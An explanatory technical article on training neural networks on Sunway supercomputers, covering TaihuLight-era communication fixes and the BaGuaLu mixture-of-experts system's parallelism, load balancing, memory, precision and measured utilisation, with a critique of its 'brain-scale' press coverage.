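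The standard All-Reduce program handled this badly. With 1,024 nodes, each node first swaps half of its gradients with one partner, then a quarter with another, then an eighth, and so on for ten steps. Each node then has the complete sum for 1/1,024 of the gradients, and a second phase reverses the pattern to give every node the full result. The software numbered the nodes one supernode at a time, so the partners in the first two steps, which exchange the most data, were always in different supernodes.

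Fang and colleagues fixed this by renumbering the nodes, assigning consecutive numbers to each supernode in turn. The larger exchanges then stayed inside a supernode, and only the two smallest crossed between supernodes. In the first phase, the share of its gradients that each node sent over the slow links fell from 75% to about 0.3%, or from 73 MB to 0.3 MB for ResNet-50, which has 97.7 MB of parameters. The team also moved the additions from the management cores to the computing cores and combined the gradients of all layers into one large message.

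With 1,024 nodes, ResNet-50 trained up to 928 times as fast as on one node, an efficiency of 91%. AlexNet trained at most 715 times as fast. It has more than twice as many parameters to synchronise and needs less computation per image, so communication took between 30% and 60% of its training time.

The network had performed well, but each node was slow. At the speeds in the table, 1,024 Sunway nodes trained ResNet-50 about as fast as 200 K40m cards would have with perfect scaling. Using more nodes would also have run into a limit on batch size. The best methods of the time could train ResNet-50 on batches of up to about 32,000 images without losing accuracy, and 1,024 nodes with 32 images each already reached that limit. At 32 images per node, all 40,960 nodes would have needed a batch of 1.3 million images, roughly the whole ImageNet training set.

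Li and colleagues encountered the batch limit when they trained English–Chinese translation networks on up to 800 nodes. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. The best score fell from about 30 with 100 nodes and a batch of 8,000 sentences to 28 with 800 nodes and a batch of 64,000, so they chose a batch of 8,000. A larger model could still use all 800 nodes at that batch size, because ten sentences per node were enough to fill each node's 32 GB of memory.

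These networks also suited the chip less well than image classifiers did. They use the exponential function constantly, and Sunway's standard routine for it looked up values in main memory, with each lookup taking more than 100 cycles. The team replaced it with a formula that the cores could evaluate from their scratchpads. This change and a faster softmax, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities for each word, cut a training step from 67 seconds to 8.3. An Nvidia TITAN X graphics card took 0.71 seconds. Training this network was 580 times as fast on 800 nodes as on one, so the 800 nodes were equivalent to about 50 of those cards.

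### The cost of hand-written software

Getting even this performance took a lot of specialist programming. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2019) explain in *swATOP* that each combination of image size, filter size and channel count may need its own version of a routine, and that the compiler was often too limited to produce good code. Their tool, swATOP, generates many versions and uses a model of the chip to predict which will run fastest. It beat the best hand-written code in over 88% of cases and took minutes, while testing the versions on the machine took days. Its core matrix routines were still written by hand in assembly code.

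*swTVM* (2019) adapted TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, to the same processor. Gao and colleagues found that the code it generated ran much slower than the manual versions because it did not use the buses between cores and made poor use of the two instruction pipelines.

### What later Sunway work kept

The neural networks trained on TaihuLight were small by current standards. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, while Apertus has 70 billion. Training Apertus on the whole of TaihuLight would take more than eight years, assuming the 19% utilisation that VGG-16 reached on a single chip and no losses to communication.

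GPUs were already far faster. Nvidia's V100 offered 125 TFLOP/s for machine learning, about 40 times the peak of SW26010. TaihuLight as a whole had a theoretical peak of 125 PFLOP/s. Summit, the American machine that replaced it as the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018, sustained 999 PFLOP/s while training a network to recognise extreme weather, according to The Next Platform's *Running TensorFlow at Petascale and Beyond*.

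Later Sunway systems addressed the arithmetic problem but not the memory problem. The SW26010-Pro, the chip on which the BaGuaLu team trained in 2022, is faster in FP16 than in FP64 but still uses ordinary DRAM, so its programmers kept the older methods of managing data by hand. For example, the operator library in *Deep Neural Network Operator Acceleration Library Optimization Based on Domestic Many-core Processor* loads data while the cores are calculating, as swDNN did. The later systems also kept the supernodes, so programmers still had to keep the heaviest traffic within each supernode.

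## How BaGuaLu trained a model across 96,000 Sunway processors

BaGuaLu is a system for training mixture-of-experts models on the successor to Sunway TaihuLight. A team centred on Tsinghua University built it and named it after the alchemist's furnace in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. The team presented it in April 2022 at PPoPP, a parallel-programming conference, whose programme describes it as the first work targeting "brain scale" models on an entire exascale supercomputer (PPoPP, 2022). The phrase refers to the largest model, which has 174 trillion parameters. The team compared that number to the number of synapses in a human brain.

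Five members of the team also wrote a companion article in Chinese, *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2022). They name four problems they had to solve: how to divide the work, how to store the data, which number formats to use and how to keep the load even. The hardware shaped most of their solutions.

### The SW26010-Pro and the new Sunway machine

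The new machine has no widely used official name, and published descriptions disagree about its size. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of a quantum computer run on 107,520 nodes. *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives a total of 108,960 nodes, while *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives 102,400. The location is also uncertain, and the online reference page *New Sunway* gives it as "maybe" Qingdao. BaGuaLu used 96,000 nodes, with a total of 37.4 million cores.

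Each node has one SW26010-Pro. The chip keeps the layout of its predecessor, but Zhu and colleagues list several improvements:

| | SW26010 (TaihuLight) | SW26010-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 4 | 6 |
| Peak speed, FP64 | 3.1 TFLOP/s | 14 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 307 GB/s |
| Scratchpad per computing core | 64 KB | 256 KB |
| Vector width of computing cores | 256 bits | 512 bits |
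| Data exchange between computing cores | Register buses | Remote memory access |

The Next Platform gives clock speeds of 2.25 GHz for the computing cores and 2.1 GHz for the management cores. A 512-bit vector holds eight FP64 numbers, and multiplying and adding each one counts as two operations, so each core performs 16 operations per cycle. The 384 computing cores, 64 in each core group, therefore reach a peak of 384 × 16 × 2.25 billion = 13.8 TFLOP/s. The BaGuaLu paper's figure of 14.03 TFLOP/s appears to also include the six management cores.

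The paper gives 14.03 TFLOP/s for FP32 too, so halving the length of the numbers again brings no gain in speed. (The descriptions conflict here too, since *New Sunway* also cites 27.6 TFLOP/s.) But with 16-bit numbers, the chip reaches 55.30 TFLOP/s, almost four times as much. The old chip had no fast 16-bit arithmetic, so adding it was the most important change for training.

Real programs can come close to these speeds. The quantum simulation by Liu and colleagues sustained 4.4 EFLOP/s using both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, about 74% of the 16-bit peak of the nodes it used. This was a favourable case because the team could split the problem into large pieces that different nodes worked on almost independently, whereas training requires far more communication between nodes.

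Memory improved less than arithmetic did. Each core group has 16 GB of DDR4, a newer type of ordinary DRAM, which delivers 51.2 GB/s. A node therefore has 96 GB and 307.2 GB/s. To keep its arithmetic units busy at 16 bits, the chip has to perform:

55,300 ÷ 307.2 ≈ 180 FLOP per byte

The older SW26010 needed about 22 arithmetic operations per byte of memory traffic in FP64 to keep its processing units busy. The SW26010-Pro's ratio of 180 is high, but the first version of Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip when the team did this work, needed about 200. The SW26010-Pro had between a fifth and a sixth of the A100's arithmetic speed and about a fifth of its memory bandwidth, so it was slower in both respects but similarly balanced.

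The network was a bigger handicap. As on TaihuLight, nodes within a supernode of 256 can all communicate at full speed, but traffic to other supernodes shares links with much less total bandwidth. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* gives the ratio as 256 to 48. When every node sends data out of its supernode at once, each gets only 3/16 of its full bandwidth, compared with a quarter on TaihuLight. BaGuaLu's 96,000 nodes filled 375 supernodes, so a careless division of the work would have sent almost all traffic over these shared links.

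### One process per node

A process is a running copy of a program with its own memory. Programmers on Sunway machines often run one process on each core group, as Zhu and colleagues did with 653,760 processes on 108,960 nodes. Each process then uses the memory closest to it, but has only 16 GB. BaGuaLu instead runs one process on each chip, with access to all 96 GB. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) used the same arrangement to give each process more memory.

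Running one large process per node rather than six smaller ones suits a mixture-of-experts model. The larger process can hold bigger experts, and each node stores one copy of the layers that every token uses instead of six. Using one process per node also simplifies All-to-All communication. With 96,000 processes, there are about 9 billion sender–receiver pairs. Six processes per node would create 36 times as many, each with a smaller message and its own fixed delay.

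However, the programmer now has to manage data spread across six separate memories. The data can be moved by direct memory access (DMA), which copies a block between main memory and a core's scratchpad, or by remote memory access (RMA), which copies data between the scratchpads of cores in the same group. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) gives theoretical bandwidths of 307 GB/s for DMA and 460 GB/s for RMA, but only for long, contiguous pieces of data.

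Neural networks often need data in a different order from how it is stored in memory. Suppose a matrix is stored row by row and each core needs a few of its columns. Fetching the columns directly would mean collecting thousands of tiny pieces, which is very slow with DMA. Each core can get its columns much faster by fetching long stretches of rows with DMA and then exchanging pieces with its neighbours through RMA. swDNN had shared data between cores for a similar reason, using the old chip's register buses.

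Combining the two kinds of transfer raised BaGuaLu's measured bandwidth from 0.24 GB/s to 240 GB/s, or 78% of the theoretical limit. At these speeds, the time needed to read 1.8 billion 16-bit parameters from memory once would fall from 15 seconds to 15 milliseconds. The thousandfold gain reflects the chip's poor handling of scattered data as much as the quality of the new method. Programmers who use the chip's memory well on other problems get a similar share of its theoretical bandwidth. Zhu and colleagues, for example, sustained 73% on HPCG.

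### MoDa: choosing which traffic stays inside a supernode

BaGuaLu divides the work using a method called MoDa, which combines data parallelism with mixture-of-experts (MoE) parallelism. In data parallelism, copies of the same experts combine their gradients through All-Reduce. In MoE parallelism, nodes hold different experts and exchange tokens through All-to-All.

The nodes form a grid in which each one takes part in both patterns. With 375 supernodes of 256 nodes, there are two natural ways to lay the grid over the machine:

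- Each supernode holds a complete set of experts, spread over its 256 nodes. Tokens stay inside the supernode, and the 375 copies of each expert have to combine their gradients across the thin links.
- All 256 nodes in a supernode hold the same experts, and different supernodes hold different ones. Gradients stay inside the supernode, and tokens have to cross the thin links.

The better choice depends on which pattern moves more data. Suppose All-Reduce moves 16 times as much data as All-to-All, and let one unit be the time the All-to-All traffic would take inside a supernode. Traffic between supernodes takes 16/3, or about 5.3, times as long as the same traffic inside a supernode.

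| Mapping | All-Reduce time | All-to-All time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-All inside supernodes, All-Reduce between them | 16 × 16/3 = 85.3 | 1 | 86.3 |
| All-Reduce inside supernodes, All-to-All between them | 16 | 16/3 = 5.3 | 21.3 |

Keeping the gradients inside the supernode cuts communication time by a factor of four. The first mapping would be faster if All-to-All moved more data than All-Reduce, and the two mappings would be equally fast if both operations moved the same amount.

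A ratio of 16 is realistic for a machine with so many nodes. Take a typical expert with two matrices, one that expands a token from width d to width 4d and one that shrinks it back. It has 8d² parameters. An efficient All-Reduce makes each node send about two numbers per parameter, or 16d² in all. A token that visits two experts travels out and back twice in the forward pass, and its gradients do the same in the backward pass, which makes eight trips of d numbers each. If each node has one such expert per layer and starts with t tokens, then:

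All-Reduce ÷ All-to-All = 16d² ÷ 8td = 2d ÷ t

With a width of 4,096 and 512 tokens per node, the ratio is 16. Across 96,000 nodes, 512 tokens each is already 49 million tokens per step, about three times the batch in the Swiss scaling tests on Alps. More tokens per node would lower the ratio, but the batch would soon become too large for efficient learning, the same limit that Li and colleagues met on TaihuLight. So All-Reduce tends to dominate when a very large machine trains many copies of the same experts.

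The team measured 386 PFLOP/s with the better mapping, 64% more than the 235 PFLOP/s with the other. The gain is much less than a factor of four because the mapping affects only communication, and a training step also involves a lot of computation. If the ratio of 16 applied to that test and no communication overlapped with computation, these speeds would imply about 80 units of computation per step. Communication would then take about a fifth of the step under the better mapping and about half under the other.

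The team achieved these gains without changing the hardware or the model. swCaffe had done something similar on TaihuLight by renumbering the nodes, but it had only one pattern of heavy traffic to place. An MoE model has two, and a supernode can speed up only one of them, so some heavy traffic always has to cross the lower-bandwidth links between supernodes.

### SWIPE: equal work for every expert

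An MoE model's gating network tends to send more tokens to some experts than to others. The nodes with popular experts take longer, and the others must wait for them at the next All-to-All exchange. If one expert out of thousands receives three times the average load, the expert computation in that layer takes three times as long as it would with a balanced load.

BaGuaLu's remedy, SWIPE, gives every expert an equal load. Each expert has a quota, and tokens above the quota go to experts that still have room. Suppose the gating network assigns five of eight tokens to the first of four experts, one to the second, two to the third and none to the fourth. The quota is two, so SWIPE moves three tokens from the first expert, one to the second and two to the fourth. The slowest node now processes two tokens instead of five. However, three of the eight tokens go to an expert that the gating network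 did not pick for them.

Google's GShard and Switch Transformer instead limit how many tokens each expert processes, and tokens over the limit skip the expert layer. The guide to NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*, a standard tool for training such models on GPUs, recommends an auxiliary loss, which penalizes the gating network during training for spreading tokens unevenly. By default the package processes every token, however uneven the loads are.

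An auxiliary loss leaves the choice of expert to the gating network, but it can even out the loads only on average. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor system from Tsinghua that runs on up to 12,288 GPUs, explains that the training system calculates its correction from past batches, so it cannot account for an unusual mix of tokens in the next one. The paper reports that the load on the busiest part of the system stayed below 1.2 times the average in 97.1% of training steps but reached as much as 2.6 times the average in the rest. SWIPE avoids these spikes because it acts after the gating network has chosen experts for the current batch.

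Whether equal loads justify overriding the gating network depends on the stage of training. A new gating network chooses almost at random, so overriding it probably does little harm. Later, when experts have specialised, sending a token to the wrong one is more likely to hurt the model's predictions. Zhai and colleagues note that early MoE systems were severely imbalanced throughout training and that better routing methods have since largely fixed this. SWIPE dates from that earlier period. Today it would mostly correct small differences in load, while still overriding the gating network in nearly every step.

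Equal loads also make memory use predictable. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on 512 GPUs, a spike could exhaust a GPU's memory and crash the whole job. Restarting took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. A similar crash on 96,000 nodes would waste far more computing time.

### ParO: sharing out the optimiser step

After All-Reduce, every node that holds a copy of an expert has the same summed gradients. In ordinary data parallelism, each of these nodes then updates all of the expert's parameters, duplicating the others' work, and stores the full optimiser state. For Adam, the most common optimiser, the state is two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square.

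ParO, BaGuaLu's parallel optimiser, divides the update work and the optimiser state among the nodes that hold copies of the same parameters. If 256 nodes hold the same expert, each updates 1/256 of the expert's parameters and stores the running averages for that part only. The nodes then exchange the results, so that each has the complete updated expert for the next step.

The division need not add traffic. An optimiser of this kind updates the parameters between the two phases of All-Reduce, when each node has the finished sum for its own slice of the gradients. The second phase then distributes the new parameters instead of the gradients. Microsoft's ZeRO uses the same principle on GPUs, and Zhai and colleagues treat it as a standard part of large-scale training.

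The savings matter on a chip with slow memory. In mixed precision, updating one parameter with Adam reads and writes about 28 bytes and does very little arithmetic. Updating 1.8 billion parameters moves about 51 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds at 240 GB/s. If 256 nodes share the update, each finishes its part in less than a millisecond, not counting the exchange of results, which the nodes would have needed anyway.

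### How 174 trillion parameters fit

The 174-trillion-parameter model had three layers, and each node held one expert in each layer. Leaving aside the small share of parameters in the layers that all tokens use, each node had to store:

174 × 10^12 ÷ 96,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^9 parameters

Each layer had 96,000 experts, each with about 600 million parameters. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues list 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, two more recent leading Chinese models. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion total parameters.

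Parameters are only part of what a node has to store during training. With Adam and the usual form of mixed precision, the requirement per node is:

| Data | Bytes per parameter | GB per node |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters | 2 | 3.6 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 3.6 |
| FP32 master copy of the parameters | 4 | 7.3 |
| Adam's two running averages in FP32 | 8 | 14.5 |
| Total | 16 | 29.0 |

Choosing each layer's precision separately would change these figures somewhat. But using 29 GB of the 96 GB leaves 67 GB for the shared layers, communication buffers and activations (the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass). The 29 GB would not fit in the 16 GB of a single core group.

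The whole machine has 2.8 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Matching that with GPUs would have taken about 35,000 A100s of the larger, 80 GB type. The Sunway chip's ordinary DRAM slowed it down but was cheap enough to install in large amounts, so the machine could hold a very large model more easily than it could train one.

Each node held one expert per layer, and no expert had a second copy. MoDa therefore could not limit the All-to-All exchange to fewer supernodes, and the exchange had to span all 375. ParO could not divide the experts' update among nodes either, so each node did the full 0.2 seconds of work itself. Both techniques save the most on smaller models, which leave room for many copies of each expert.

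The number of experts also sets a minimum batch size. When an expert processes t tokens, the forward pass performs 2t operations for each 16-bit parameter, or t operations per byte. Each expert therefore needs about 180 tokens to reach the 180 FLOP per byte that keeps the chip busy. With 96,000 experts in a layer and two experts per token, a batch must contain at least 8.6 million tokens, even if SWIPE spreads them evenly across the experts.

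### Loading data and saving checkpoints

Even reading the training data is difficult on a system of this size. Each step needs only about 200 MB for the entire machine (512 tokens per node, at four bytes each), but if 96,000 processes open files at the same moment, the servers that keep track of those files have to handle all the requests at once, and the processors sit idle until they do. BaGuaLu therefore has its own data loader. The general remedy is to read data in a few large blocks and fetch the next batch while the processors are still working on the current one. According to *New Sunway*, the machine also has a second network solely for storage traffic, so reading files does not compete with All-Reduce and All-to-All.

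Saving the model is harder because there is so much data to write. Training programs regularly write a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser state from which they can resume after a failure. With 96,000 nodes, failures are frequent even if each node is very reliable. If each node failed once every ten years on average, there would be a failure about every 55 minutes.

A full checkpoint of the largest model, including the FP32 master copy and Adam's running averages, would take 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.1 petabytes. Saving it at one terabyte per second would take 35 minutes, which is most of the time between failures in that example. Saving only the 16-bit parameters would reduce this to 348 terabytes and about six minutes, but the optimiser would have to rebuild its running averages after each restart.

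When a smaller model has many copies of each expert, the checkpoint needs only one. The MoDa mapping determines which nodes write it. If all 256 nodes of a supernode hold the same experts, every supernode has to save its own set, though each node can write a different part. If each supernode holds a complete set, a single supernode can save the whole model.

The BaGuaLu paper describes the mapping inconsistently. Its passage on checkpoints reverses the mapping that kept All-Reduce inside the supernode. The reversed mapping would be slower with the traffic in the example above, but it would be the right choice for a model with heavier All-to-All traffic. The passage may describe a configuration for such a model, or it may be a mistake. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to measure both kinds of traffic to choose between the mappings.

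### Choosing the precision layer by layer

The chip is nearly four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with FP32, so BaGuaLu needed to do as much of its arithmetic as possible in 16 bits. Nvidia's Apex, a mixed-precision library that many researchers used at the time, offered two standard recipes. O1 keeps the parameters in FP32 and converts numbers for each operation, using FP16 for matrix products and FP32 for operations in which rounding errors do more damage. O2 converts almost the entire model to FP16 and keeps an FP32 master copy for the optimiser.

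Neither recipe worked for BaGuaLu, and both have weaknesses that would matter for a huge MoE model on Sunway hardware. O1 spends too much time converting numbers between formats. Reading 1.8 billion FP32 parameters and writing them back in 16 bits moves about 11 GB, which takes 45 milliseconds at 240 GB/s. If each expert receives 1,024 tokens, all of its matrix products in a training step take about 200 milliseconds at peak speed. Converting the parameters once per step would add more than a fifth to that time, not counting any conversions of the data that flows between layers. O1 also saves less memory, because it keeps the FP32 parameters alongside the temporary 16-bit versions.

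O2 avoids most of this work but exposes more of the model to the limits of FP16. The largest number that FP16 can represent is 65,504, and anything below about 0.00000006 in magnitude becomes zero. Gradients are often that small. The usual solution is loss scaling. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and then divides the gradients by that factor before the update. However, a factor large enough to keep the smallest gradients from becoming zero can push the largest beyond 65,504.

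A mixture of experts makes it harder to find a good scaling factor. A shared layer's gradients come from every token in the batch, while an expert's come only from the tokens it received, so the two can differ greatly in size. The gating network is also more sensitive to rounding. A small error in its scores can change which expert a token goes to, whereas the same error in an ordinary layer changes the output only slightly.

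BaGuaLu sets the precision of each layer separately. Layers that tolerate 16-bit arithmetic use it throughout, which avoids constant conversions, while sensitive layers stay in FP32. Researchers have to find out which layers are sensitive and may need to check again when they change the model.

The speedup depends on the share of arithmetic done in 16-bit layers. If that share is half, a program limited only by arithmetic runs 1.6 times as fast as in FP32. At 90% it runs three times as fast, and at 99% it runs 3.8 times as fast, close to the maximum of 3.9. In an MoE model, the experts do most of the arithmetic and the gating network does very little, so keeping the gating network in FP32 barely slows the program. If the experts needed FP32, the program would lose most of the benefit of the chip's faster 16-bit units.

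## What the BaGuaLu experiment showed and what it did not

The BaGuaLu team measured training speed for models of three sizes, each on 96,000 nodes. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He et al., 2022) reports a headline result of more than 1 EFLOP/s in mixed precision for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters. A smaller model ran slightly faster, and the largest, with 174 trillion parameters, ran far slower.

### Speed and utilisation

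96,000 chips have a combined peak of 5.3 EFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (55.30 TFLOP/s each) and 1.35 EFLOP/s in FP32 (14.03 TFLOP/s each). The last three columns are calculated from the measured speeds.

| Parameters | Sustained speed (EFLOP/s) | Per node (TFLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP32 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1.180 | 12.3 | 22% | 88% |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 | 10.4 | 19% | 74% |
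| 174 trillion | 0.230 | 2.4 | 4% | 17% |

The 16-bit column is the better measure of utilisation, because most of the arithmetic is in the experts, which use 16 bits. It slightly understates utilisation, since BaGuaLu keeps its sensitive layers in FP32 and so could not have reached 5.3 EFLOP/s. If 90% of the operations used 16 bits, the ceiling would be about 4.1 EFLOP/s and the smallest model would have reached 29% of it.

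The FP32 column looks much more flattering, but it compares a mixed-precision program with the peak of the slower arithmetic. It does show that even the fastest run stayed below the theoretical speed of the FP32 units. (If the higher FP32 figure in *New Sunway* is right, the percentages in that column fall by about half.)

A utilisation of 22% is respectable for a home-grown processor with ordinary DRAM. The Swiss team got about 31% on Alps with Nvidia chips and software. Zhai and colleagues' results for BaGuaLu's successor are another useful comparison, because Jidong Zhai worked on both systems and the two machines have similar theoretical peaks. The successor's 12,288 GPUs had a theoretical peak of 5.9 EFLOP/s and sustained 2.0 EFLOP/s on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. BaGuaLu's best speed was 59% of that sustained speed, with nearly eight times as many processors. Some of the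 difference must come from four more years of work on training software.

### Why the largest model ran so slowly

BaGuaLu's speed fell by only 15% when the model grew from 1.93 to 14.5 trillion parameters, but by 77% when it grew from 14.5 to 174 trillion. This is probably because some of the work in a training step depends on the number of parameters, no matter how few tokens the step processes.

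The optimiser step is the easiest of these overheads to estimate. With ParO, each node updates 1/96,000 of the parameters. At 28 bytes per parameter and 240 GB/s, that takes about 2 milliseconds for the smallest model, 18 for the middle one and 211 for the largest. If each expert in the largest model received 1,024 tokens, its matrix products would take about 200 milliseconds at peak speed. The optimiser step alone would then limit utilisation to about half, or to about 11% with 128 tokens per expert.

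Communication probably took longer. Each of the model's three layers needs two All-to-All exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for a total of 12 per step. In the simplest form of All-to-All, every node sends a message to each of the other 95,999, which adds up to 1.15 million messages per node per step. At a fixed delay of one microsecond per message, sending them would take more than a second. Most would be empty, because a node with 512 tokens, each going to two experts, has data for at most 1,024 destinations. Programmers can bundle messages by supernode, but then nodes have to forward one another's tokens.

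Together, these estimates give a utilisation of about 13% at 1,024 tokens per expert. Measured utilisation was 4%, so the real run must have had fewer tokens per expert, slower communication or other delays.

A smaller model can avoid much of this. If all 256 nodes in a supernode hold the same experts, each node needs to exchange tokens with only 374 others, one in each of the other supernodes. Recent systems use even smaller groups. In their largest test, Zhai and colleagues spread each layer's 256 experts over groups of 128 GPUs, so no token had to be sent outside its group.

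The network also affects how well training scales as a machine grows. In weak scaling, each node keeps the same amount of work, so the batch grows with the machine. In strong scaling, the batch stays the same size, so each node gets a smaller part of it. Strong scaling is harder because All-Reduce moves the same amount of data per node even when the node processes fewer tokens.

The MoDa example in the previous section illustrates the difference. A step there took about 80 units of computation, 16 of All-Reduce and 5.3 of All-to-All. Doubling the number of nodes with the same total batch would halve the computation and All-to-All but leave All-Reduce at 16. The step would then run 1.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 86%, and a second doubling would lower the efficiency to 68%. Weak scaling would avoid this loss, but only until the batch became too large for efficient learning.

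MoE training has also scaled well on other scientific machines, though with smaller models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports about 90% efficiency when going from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles on Aurora, the American machine with Intel GPUs. That model had 220 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as BaGuaLu's smallest. The Aurora project also pretrained MoE models on trillions of tokens, which BaGuaLu did not attempt.

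### What the team trained

A speed test needs only a few training steps and can use random parameters, because multiplying two matrices takes the same time whether or not the model has learned anything. To show that a model has learned, researchers need a falling loss and then tests of what the model can do.

The BaGuaLu paper includes one loss curve, for the 1.93-trillion-parameter model. The team trained it for 500 iterations on half the machine, "due to budgetary concerns", and the loss fell to about 3.46. At that loss, predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a choice among e^3.46, or about 32, equally likely tokens.

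The paper describes this as near convergence and cites *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021), which presented a Chinese model for text and images built at Alibaba and Tsinghua. Judging by the M6 results, that description seems generous. BaGuaLu used the same training data as M6, and several members of the M6 team also worked on it.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
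| BaGuaLu, smallest model | 1.93 trillion | 3.46 | 32 |
| M6-T, base model | 1.4 billion | 2.65 | 14 |
| M6-100B | 100 billion | 2.30 | 10 |

The second row comes from *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study at Alibaba that trained this model for 500,000 steps on eight GPUs. The two projects used different mixes of training tasks, so small differences in loss mean little, but a gap of 0.8 is large and suggests that BaGuaLu's model still needed most of its training.

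The number of steps is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues used their first 500 steps just to warm up the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Each BaGuaLu step would have covered far more data. At 512 tokens per node, half the machine would process about 25 million tokens per step, but 500 steps would still cover only about 12 billion, or about a ninth of the 112 billion tokens in the M6 dataset.

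The effect of SWIPE on model quality is also unknown, because there is only one curve and no run without SWIPE to compare it with. Yang and colleagues had tested a gentler way of balancing the load, an auxiliary loss, and the balanced model ended with a slightly worse loss than the unbalanced one, 2.69 against 2.65. Balancing the experts can be worthwhile for speed, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the model.

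The 174-trillion-parameter model was a demonstration of capacity. It had three layers, whereas M6-100B and the trillion-parameter model in M6-T both had 24. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a deeper network can build up more complex features.

The model also had far too many experts for the available data. If each token visited two of a layer's 96,000 experts, one pass through the entire M6 dataset would give each expert about 2.3 million tokens. Each expert had about 600 million parameters, so it would see one token for every 260 parameters. Apertus was trained on more than 200 tokens *per* parameter. At 0.230 EFLOP/s, the experts' arithmetic for a single pass would take only about three hours, so speed was not the main obstacle to completing one. But the experts would need many thousands of times as much new data to learn much, and speed would be a serious obstacle to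 training on that amount.

The paper reports no downstream tests, which measure performance on practical tasks such as answering questions, for any of the three models. Lin and colleagues did test M6. In one test, with 200 questions about images, their 10-billion-parameter version scored 74.7%, compared with 66.8% for a baseline. Google's *Switch Transformers* (2021) found that improvements in pretraining did not carry over fully to other tasks, so such tests are worth running even when the loss looks good.

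Training a trillion-parameter model did not require a supercomputer at the time, either. Yang and colleagues fitted a model of that size on 480 Nvidia V100s, although limited resources and unstable hardware restricted training of their improved version to 30,000 steps. Later in 2021, Alibaba researchers trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs in ten days. BaGuaLu's achievement was to run such models on a domestic processor, across almost an entire machine, at a useful fraction of its peak speed.

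### The "brain-scale" claim

Most press coverage appeared in June 2022, two months after the conference talk, and focused on the largest model. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* reported that the machine had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain". Cuthbertson's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* (Independent, 2022) described the architecture as equally complex. It also mistakenly gave the machine the TOP500 rank of TaihuLight, the older Sunway machine.

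The researchers had encouraged this reading with their comparison to synapses, but in their conference abstract they claim only that BaGuaLu has the "capability to train" a model with 174 trillion parameters. In the Chinese abstract of the companion article, Ma and colleagues say that the team trained one.

The figures of 5.3 and 4.4 EFLOP/s published for the machine measure different things. The first is the theoretical 16-bit peak of 96,000 nodes, and the second is the speed that Liu and colleagues sustained in their quantum simulation. The 174-trillion-parameter model ran at about a twentieth of either speed. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* mistook the two figures for conflicting claims about the machine's performance and concluded that its published figures were unreliable.

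The parameters of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model take up only 58 terabytes in FP32, and the 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes of memory between them. But The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* assumed that this model was the largest the nodes could hold in FP32, so it could not explain how 174 trillion parameters would fit without 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

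The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* was more careful, reporting that the team had trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model and shown that the two larger ones were possible. It also noted that the experiments revealed problems that had to be solved before supercomputers could be used to train models on this scale. One example is the limited bandwidth between supernodes.

The comparison with the brain has several problems. The number of synapses is uncertain, and TweakTown mentions estimates as high as 1,000 trillion. A synapse is also a living connection whose behaviour changes with time and chemistry, while a parameter is one stored number. The most important problem is that a network has all its parameters before training begins, when its output is still noise, so the parameter count measures how much the network could store, not what it has learned.

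Parameter counts are not comparable even between artificial networks if one is sparse and the other dense. With two experts per layer, a token in the 174-trillion-parameter model would use about 3.6 billion expert parameters, or 0.002% of the total, plus the shared layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, uses all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, so it does dozens of times as much computation per token with a thousandth of the parameters. *Switch Transformers* describes a similar reversal within one family of models, where the version with 395 billion parameters needs nearly ten times as much computation per sequence as the one with 1.6 trillion.

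Extra experts do help. Yang and colleagues compared models of 100 billion, 250 billion and 1 trillion parameters that used similar amounts of computation, and the larger ones reached a lower loss. But a sparse parameter improves a model much less than a dense one. M6-100B, with 1,024 experts, reached a loss of 2.30, while the dense M6-10B reached a slightly better 2.25 with a tenth of the parameters. However, M6-10B took about twice as long to train and had the advantage of earlier training on text.

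## Large-model work on Sunway and Tianhe machines since 2022

No developer of a widely used language model appears to have publicly reported training it on a Sunway or Tianhe supercomputer. Even Tsinghua's successor to BaGuaLu runs on GPUs. Research on the Sunway and Tianhe machines has continued, but most of it concerns faster routines for parts of a training step, software for running trained models, and fairly specialised neural networks inside scientific simulations.

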